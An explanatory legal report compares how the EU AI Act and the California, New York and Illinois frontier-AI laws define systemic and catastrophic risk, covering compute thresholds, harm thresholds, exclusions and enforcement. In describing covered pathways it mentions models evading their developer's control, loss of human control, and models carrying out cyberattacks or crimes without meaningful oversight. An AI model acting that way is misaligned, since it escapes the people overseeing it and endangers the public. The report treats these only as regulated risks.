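# How the EU, US states and the UK define catastrophic AI risk, and what the differences mean

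## What does a legal definition of catastrophic AI risk have to settle?

Several governments regulate the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their rules depend on a legal term for very large harm. A developer whose model or accident falls under that term may have to test the model, publish its safety plans or report to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". California, New York and Illinois use "catastrophic risk", which all three define in nearly the same words. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute and relies on companies' voluntary commitments and the government's own risk assessments.

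Suppose a criminal group uses one of these models to break into a payments company, causing $300 million in damage but hurting nobody. Under California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The developer would probably not have to report the attack to California. In the EU, an event that causes "serious harm to property" counts as a "serious incident", and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* sets no minimum amount of damage. If the AI Act's stricter rules cover the model, its developer would probably have to report the attack in the EU.

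### The regimes

The AI Act, the oldest of the four laws, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models followed a year later, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York passed its own act in 2025 and then rewrote it to follow California's model. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state to adopt that model. Its main addition is a compulsory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

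Unlike the other entries in the table, the British one is a set of promises by AI companies, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 companies that have made these commitments.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Legal force | Term | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | Binding | Systemic risk | In force 1 August 2024; general-purpose AI rules from 2 August 2025 |
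| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Binding | Catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Binding | Catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Binding | Catastrophic risk | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
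| UK | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, alongside government risk assessment | Voluntary | No statutory term | May 2024 |

### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from very large and varied data and can serve many purposes, from writing software to answering medical questions. EU law calls much the same thing a general-purpose AI model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. Newsom commissioned this expert study around the time of the veto.

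"Most capable" is hard to define in a statute. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* to the AI Act acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. A law that waited for that understanding would take effect after the release it was meant to govern. Legislators have therefore used a measure that developers can calculate in advance, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

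During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters, or weights, to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The legal thresholds concern this total. (CSIS defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which measures a machine's speed instead.) The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 12 days. The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high, at 10^25.

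Compute serves as a proxy for capability because developers have generally made models more capable by making them larger and training them on more data, both of which require more operations. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations". CSIS traces the American thresholds to President Biden's since-rescinded 2023 executive order on AI, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark.

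Compute also has practical advantages as a proxy. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on compute does well on simplicity and early application, but it is harder to verify because outsiders often have to rely on estimates, such as those from the research group Epoch AI.

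The larger weakness of a compute threshold is that better algorithms keep increasing the capability developers can get from the same number of operations. This is why Recital 111 calls for adjusting the threshold over time and adding capability benchmarks. Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill targeted.

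There are already signs of this mismatch. Bommasani and colleagues listed eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025. According to CSIS, Epoch AI placed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and only one of the eight, xAI's Grok-3, is among them. Some of the gap may come from missing estimates, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the list of eight also includes R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that reportedly cost about $6 million to train, though CSIS thinks the full cost was much higher. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that lawmakers be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

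### The parts of a definition

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. The definition of the risk has to settle many other questions, and the answers to several of them could exclude the $300 million attack.

A legal definition must first specify whose conduct and which models it covers. The state definition covers only risks from a "frontier developer's" handling of a "frontier model". If the criminals had used a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, the risk would not legally have been catastrophic, whatever the damage. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

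A legal definition also has to settle which risk pathways count, meaning the ways in which a model does harm. The state laws have a closed list: a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The attack on the payments company might not qualify, even if it cost $2 billion, because people directed it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk contains no such list. With a closed list, developers know what to test for, but the law misses dangers that nobody thought to include. An open definition can cover those dangers, but it leaves the detail to another document, which in the EU is a voluntary Code of Practice.

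The state laws set the harm threshold as a pair of numbers, so they also need rules for which harm to count. They count only harm "arising from a single incident", so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each might never add up to a catastrophe. They count damage to intangible property as well as tangible. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from damage to property, which matters a great deal after a cyberattack on a listed firm. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk uses a verbal standard instead of numbers, a "significant impact on the Union market".

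A definition also has to settle how much the model must contribute to the harm, since attackers bring their own skill and tools and the victim may have had poor defences. Under the state laws, it is enough that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only or main cause. If the attackers used it only to correct the grammar in their emails, a court would have to decide whether that contribution was material. The EU's definition of a serious incident is looser and covers events that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to.

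Legal definitions are much vaguer about likelihood than about harm. The state laws require a "foreseeable and material risk". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and includes effects that are "reasonably foreseeable". None of these texts gives a probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 60 people would be material. In practice, companies make much of this judgement themselves, since SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they set and assess their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The threshold of "more than 50 people" can therefore seem more precise than it is, because two developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite answers.

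Finally, a definition may exclude some risks. The states exclude risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risk from lawful activity of the federal government. They also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information matters most for weapons, where a developer can argue that its model only repeated information found in a textbook.

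Under the state laws, a risk must meet all of these conditions. It must come from a covered model through a listed pathway, exceed the harm threshold, have a sufficient causal link and enough likelihood, and fall outside every exclusion. The definition is therefore considerably narrower than its best-known numbers suggest. For example, lowering the death threshold from 50 to 10 would not cover a case that involves no listed pathway.

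### Three jobs for one term

A legal definition of catastrophic AI risk can determine which models a law regulates, which dangers a developer must look for, and what triggers a report to the authorities or intervention by them. Each use requires something different from the definition. A developer needs to know whether a law covers its model before training or releasing it. Risk assessment considers what could happen, whereas reporting concerns something that has already happened. Reports often have to be made with facts missing and in little time, such as the 72 hours New York allows.

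The EU uses "systemic risk" both to classify models and to set out what their providers must assess. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it belongs to the class. Classification doesn't require evidence that any particular disaster is likely. The provider of a model in this class must assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. Reporting requirements use a separate term, "serious incident".

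The state laws use compute alone to decide which models they cover, and a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue counts as large and has extra duties. Neither test depends on catastrophic risk. The laws use that term to set what a large developer's safety framework must address and to help define the "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. A Californian developer that concludes its model poses no catastrophic risk is therefore still a frontier developer and must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model. In the EU, by contrast, whether a model poses a systemic risk determines whether the stricter rules apply at all.

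The state laws use "catastrophic risk" for both forecasting and reporting, which makes the reporting rule ambiguous. Reportable events include "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model acting without human oversight had carried out the payments attack, and the attack could foreseeably have cost $2 billion, but engineers contained the loss at $300 million. On one reading, no catastrophic risk materialised, because the loss stayed under the threshold. On another, a risk of the required size did materialise but did less harm than it could have. The first reading seems more natural, but the wording does not rule out the second.

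Getting the definition right would matter more for intervention than it does for reporting, because a mistaken shutdown could take a widely used service offline, while a mistaken report creates some paperwork. California's vetoed SB 1047 included duties concerning the full shutdown of models. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

### Existential risk and ordinary harms

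Both legal terms are easily confused with "existential risk", which in philosophy and AI research usually means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. The legal definitions do not use that phrase, and they cover much smaller harms. An accident that killed 51 people would pass the states' harm threshold. Many accounts of existential risk from AI involve systems that escape human control, which is also one of the states' pathways, but a regulator can apply these laws without a view on whether AI could end humanity. "Systemic risk" also has a different meaning in finance, where it refers to the risk that one bank's failure will bring down others. The AI Act defines the term separately and ties it to the capabilities of advanced models.

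At the other end of the scale, AI already harms individuals, for example through discrimination in hiring or lending. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that most American state laws and bills on AI concern these harms. The catastrophic risk laws don't cover them. A biased lending model might treat a million applicants unfairly without involving any of the three pathways.

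The EU's boundary is less sharp. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk that include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights can also be a serious incident. Discrimination can therefore count as a systemic risk, but only if the danger is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on them. A hiring tool that rejects one applicant because of race may well break the law without meeting those conditions.

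## How does the EU define systemic risk?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk depends on another defined term, "high-impact capabilities". Under Article 3(64), as published on the European Commission's website, a model has these if its abilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The test is relative, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may fail it in 2026, without having changed, because competitors have moved ahead. The article does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or which abilities matter when one model leads in programming and another in biology.

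Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in a single long sentence, which the table splits into clauses.

| Wording of Article 3(65) | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" | The danger comes from what the most advanced models can do |
| "having a significant impact on the Union market" | The danger affects the EU's internal market, though the Act sets no minimum amount |
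| "due to their reach", or due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | The impact comes from how widely people use the models, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
| "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | The danger can spread through the products that other companies build on the models |

Parts of the Act's definition are very broad. Foreseeable effects count as well as actual ones, so a developer cannot wait for an accident before treating a danger as systemic. Harm to "society as a whole" could include almost anything. Oddly, the wording on reach does not appear to require that the impact be negative, but the Act defines risk in terms of harm, so the impact probably must still be harmful.

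The value chain is the series of companies between a model's developer and the final user. For example, a bank might buy a fraud filter from a software firm that built it on another company's model, and a flaw in the model would then affect the bank's customers. Deliberate misuse is harder to fit under the clause. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent, no defect has passed from one company to another. Misuse probably still qualifies, because the dangerous ability passes into every product that uses the model, so the danger can spread.

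The definition concerns models rather than finished products. Recital 97, in the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, explains that a model becomes an "AI system" only with further components, such as a user interface. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties.)

### How a model enters the class

A model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as one. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are evaluated using technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

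Testing every model against the best ones would be slow and contentious. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, so nobody has to show that it performs well. A model below this threshold can also have such capabilities. If one trained with 5 × 10^24 operations equals the best models on benchmarks, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has the same duty to notify the Commission.

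The 10^25 figure was still in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. If the figure no longer reflects the state of the art, the Commission must change it through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so they usually know before the model meets the condition. If a company commits in March to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations that ends in September, the two weeks would start in March. According to Recital 112, early notice matters most for models that developers plan to release as open source, because safeguards are harder to add after release.

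When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. If it does not substantiate its arguments, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays classified as one with systemic risk.

Read literally, Article 51 puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the systemic-risk class. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they point out, the law would cover a highly capable model whose safeguards were so good that it posed no such risk. The right of rebuttal reduces the practical difference between the two readings. Under either one, a highly capable model starts in the class, and the provider of a well-safeguarded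 model has to persuade the Commission to remove it.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the seven criteria in Annex XIII to the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
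- its performance on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the internal market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users

A provider can ask for reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. Article 52 does not give this right to a provider whose model entered the class through the compute presumption. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

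The Act's rules for designating models do not match its definition of systemic risk, which is a flaw in the drafting. The Commission may designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the leading models, even if its capabilities are not. Yet Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to dangers specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a moderately capable but very popular model could therefore have a duty to assess systemic risks while being able to argue that, by definition, its model has none. The Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose AI avoid the problem by describing systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". That is a sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but it goes further than the wording of the definition.

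### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
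- assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level"
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other cyberattacks

Article 55 doesn't list the risks to assess or set an acceptable level of risk. The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed it.

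Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds much easier or more destructive, for example by helping an amateur to obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
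- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond this list, starting from the five types of harm in Article 3(65). They list possible risks from their models and compare each with the essential features in the legal definition. They also consider six contributing characteristics, which Hacker and colleagues list: whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, develops quickly, compounds, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to do great harm.

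Suppose a provider notices that some users are becoming emotionally dependent on its chatbot. The risk belongs on the provider's initial list because public health is one of the five types of harm. It would be more likely to count as systemic if the provider then found that dependence grows as models become more persuasive, that millions of people use the chatbot and that the damage is hard to undo. But if older, weaker chatbots caused just as much dependence, the provider could argue that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it from the list.

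This structure was a compromise. Hacker and colleagues report that some participants in the drafting wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers, while others wanted it to give equal attention to fundamental rights. The first group largely prevailed. Although the Code's appendices list discrimination as something providers must consider, it isn't one of the four specified risks. A provider cannot skip a specified risk, but it can consider discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

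The Code lets each provider that signs it decide how much risk is acceptable. The provider writes a safety framework that sets out "risk tiers", defined mainly by what a model can do, and justifies its choice. For biological weapons, the lowest tier might cover models that only repeat textbook material, and a higher tier might cover models that can guide a biology graduate through the difficult laboratory steps. The tiers must be measurable, and each specified risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and may proceed only once the risk is acceptable.

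This process sets no fixed number of deaths or probability, so two providers could test equally dangerous models, set their tiers differently and reach opposite decisions about release. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits that freedom somewhat. Signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art techniques, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they must also send the AI Office a Model Report describing the risks and mitigations before they put a model on the market. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' tiers, even if the public cannot.

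### Fines and enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, including through direct access. It can require a provider to comply with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The definition in Article 3(65) therefore affects when the Commission can intervene, as well as what the provider has to assess.

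The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The infringement must be intentional or negligent. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. A start-up with €20 million could in theory owe €15 million. The 7% of turnover mentioned in some news reports, including The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), is the Act's maximum for prohibited uses of AI.

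The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The regulation's best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. The amendments left the definitions in Article 3(64) and (65) unchanged, along with Articles 51, 52, 55 and 101 and Annex XIII.

The amendments did change the status of codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers can rely on a code it finds adequate. But recital 41 of the amending regulation states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts Hacker and colleagues' account of the Code's legal effect. Following the Code is therefore a recognised way to show compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to assume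 that a signatory has complied.

The amendments also widened the AI Office's authority over AI systems. With some exceptions, it alone now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot based on it will therefore usually deal with the AI Office about both. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company cooperates.

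### Finance and online platforms

The term "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation. Hacker and colleagues trace its use in policy back to the Lamfalussy Report, a 1990 study of payment systems by a committee of central banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board, whose founding regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

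The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of advanced models. In finance, by contrast, the connections between institutions make a risk systemic, so a large loss that stays within one bank does not qualify. Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's approach contradicts decades of research on how failures spread through a system.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks that come from high-impact capabilities, so it excludes some risks that a financial regulator would recognise as systemic. For example, 20 investment funds might use 20 different AI models, none of them advanced, that learned from similar data. If all the models recommended selling the same bonds at once, the market could collapse. This would fall outside the Act's definition because the danger comes from the models' similarity. Recital 110 does keep part of the financial idea, since its examples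 include an event that causes "a chain reaction" affecting an entire city or field of activity.

The AI Act's use of "systemic risk" is closer to that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That law applies its systemic risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't define the term, but lists four categories of risk to assess: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and harm to public health, minors and well-being. The duties apply to a large platform even if smaller platforms pose the same risks.

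The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a very large platform builds an AI model into its service. Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a platform meeting its risk duties under the Digital Services Act also meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this arrangement only if the platform assesses the model and its recommendation algorithms together. For example, even if a model rarely produces false stories about a candidate, an algorithm that promotes whatever attracts attention could show one to millions of people.

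The AI Act refers to the "Union market" for constitutional as well as financial reasons. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power over public safety. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. Article 1 of the Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), therefore begins by stating that the law's purpose is to improve "the functioning of the internal market".

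The AI Act's legal basis in Article 114 affects both its definition of systemic risk and its main duties, which begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But Article 114 did not require legislators to make a market effect part of the definition. The Digital Services Act rests on the same article, and its systemic risk provisions contain no such condition.

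### Is the definition overspecified?

Hacker and colleagues argue that Article 3(65) is "overspecified", meaning that some of its conditions exclude real systemic risks. They object to the requirements that a risk be tied to the most advanced models and that it affect the Union market.

Much of Hacker and colleagues' objection to the tie depends on the word "specific", which they show can have three meanings. First, it could mean that the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Second, it could mean only that the risk arises from abilities that advanced models have, even if other models share them, in which case nearly everything would qualify, including errors in ordinary text generation. Third, it could mean that the level of risk must be significantly higher in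 the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that this third reading prevails. It matches the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, as well as recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capability.

On that reading, biological weapons clearly count as a systemic risk if the newest models give attackers much more help than older ones. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are harder to classify. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Chelli and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk seems less specific to them. But their errors may be more convincing, so that people act on them more often, though a provider could dispute that. Oddly, a danger can be large and still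 not count as systemic if a weaker model is equally dangerous.

Hacker and colleagues also warn of a "moving target". As better models appear, a model once at the frontier could leave the class even though it is just as dangerous and widely used. This is a fair criticism of Article 3(64), but the compute presumption makes the problem less pressing, because it continues to apply to any model above 10^25 operations, however far that model falls behind. The problem would become real if the Commission raised the threshold, since many older models could then leave the class together. The Commission could still designate the important ones individually.

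The best defence of tying systemic risk to advanced models is that the AI Act has other provisions for other harms. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification" tools, which use image models well behind the frontier to create fake sexual images of real people. Since 2 December 2026, the Act, as amended that July, has prohibited AI systems that generate such images without consent, however advanced the underlying model is, subject to conditions on the system's purpose and safeguards. A ban suits this harm better than a duty to assess systemic risk would. That leaves Article 55 for models with new abilities, where nobody yet has much experience of what might go wrong. A relative definition also keeps pace with the technology without new legislation.

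That defence leaves a gap, because many everyday chatbots fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. If hallucinations are not a systemic risk either, there may be no targeted duty to manage them. Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the decision about which models are subject to the Article 55 duties, two matters the Act combines. The law would define systemic risk broadly enough that any model could in principle pose it, and would use criteria such as compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size to decide where the duties apply. Hacker and colleagues accept that sparing small companies or focusing enforcement on the most likely sources of harm is a legitimate reason to limit those duties.

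The proposal would not necessarily bring more models under Article 55. If the thresholds stayed the same, it would mainly change what the covered companies have to assess. A leading developer could no longer dismiss a risk because older models pose it too. The Commission could also designate popular but less capable models without contradicting the definition. These changes would make the law more coherent, but they would also make compliance more expensive and could draw attention away from the most severe dangers. The case for separating the two matters is therefore good, though the present text is more workable than the criticism suggests.

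The market condition is harder to defend. If "market" is read in a narrow, economic sense, a provider could argue that a manipulated election in a small member state harms democracy without significantly affecting the market. A disaster confined to another continent might not count either. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat the market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so the election would meet the definition. But they concede that the wording is not conclusive, because the definition still seems to require a separate effect on the market.

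The market-effect condition probably makes little difference to the four specified risks, which signatories must assess without first proving such an effect. A biological weapons attack in Europe would disrupt the market anyway. The condition matters more for risks such as discrimination, which signatories must weigh against the legal definition. Even then, one can often make an economic argument. For example, biased recruitment software and credit scoring keep qualified people from getting jobs and loans.

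Hacker and colleagues would delete the condition, because the other parts of the definition already exclude minor harms. In the meantime, they propose a guideline or new recital explaining that market impact includes effects on fundamental rights. Legislators did not add one when they revised dozens of the Act's other provisions in July 2026.

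## How do California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk?

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, while the AI Act compares a model's capabilities with those of its strongest competitors. Under the states' definition, a model that falls behind its competitors can still pose a catastrophic risk. California's legislature wrote the definition for SB 53, and the other two states copied it almost word for word.

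In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". The danger must be that a frontier developer, through the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of its model, will "materially contribute" to very large harm. The harm threshold is the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

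- giving "expert-level assistance" to people who are making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

### The wording

The words "development, storage, use, or deployment" cover a model both before and after its release. If the other conditions hold, a catastrophic risk could come from thieves copying a model's weights from a company's servers, or from the company's staff losing control of a model that no customer has used.

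Either casualties or property damage can meet the harm threshold, but the two are not added together. An accident that seriously injures 51 people meets it even if nobody dies, while one that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property does not. A September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) leaves out injuries, giving the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", so a developer has to decide whether a week in hospital, for example, is enough.

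The phrase about a single incident directly follows the words on property, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only property damage and that deaths may be added up across several incidents. However, the Assembly committee's analysis lists both kinds of harm and then adds that "such harm must arise from a single incident". Californian courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear, so the limit probably applies to deaths too.

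SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" human intervention either. Suppose a criminal chooses a target and a model then carries out the rest of the attack over three weeks. The developer could argue that choosing the target was meaningful human intervention, so the attack falls outside the definition. A regulator could reply that nobody was supervising the model when it did the damage.

### The exclusions

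The exclusion for public information covers output that people can already find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". It puts into law part of a recommendation by Newsom's expert group that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

The exclusion applies only to information that is publicly available from another source in a "substantially similar form". If a model combines the steps for making a toxin from 30 scientific papers into one set of instructions and corrects the mistakes, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, because the combined instructions aren't public even though every fact in them is. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew a similar contrast between a search engine that leads someone to information about deadly pathogens and a frontier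 model that explains how to manufacture one. A developer also can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because the other source must not be a foundation model.

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" mainly matters for military and intelligence work. A developer whose model helps the US armed forces plan lawful strikes does not have to treat the resulting deaths as a catastrophic risk. California went further in SB 53's closing provisions, under which the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

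The exclusion for other software adds little, because it applies only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and the main definition already requires a material contribution. It probably reassures developers whose models are a minor part of someone else's product.

### How California arrived at this text

SB 53 is a successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Applying that test meant comparing how difficult the harms would be to cause with and without the model. That difference is what matters, but it would have been hard to prove in court.

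Legislators dropped the comparison from the final bill, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill used the term "critical harm" and required only that a model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The list of harms ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The definition in SB 1047 mattered much more than the one in SB 53, because a dispute over the meaning of "critical harm" could have determined whether a product reached the market. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to have an independent audit every year.

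Newsom's main objections were about how broadly the bill applied, not the amount of harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and ignored whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. SB 53 does little to address that complaint because it still selects models by training compute, regardless of how people use them. Its sponsors responded to the veto mainly by reducing what covered companies have to do.

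The definition changed again while SB 53 was before the legislature. A July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) records an earlier version, which the table compares with SB 1047 and the enacted text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
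| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Events that count together | Included a series of cyberattacks | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, including precise instructions to people | Conducting or assisting in any cyberattack | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
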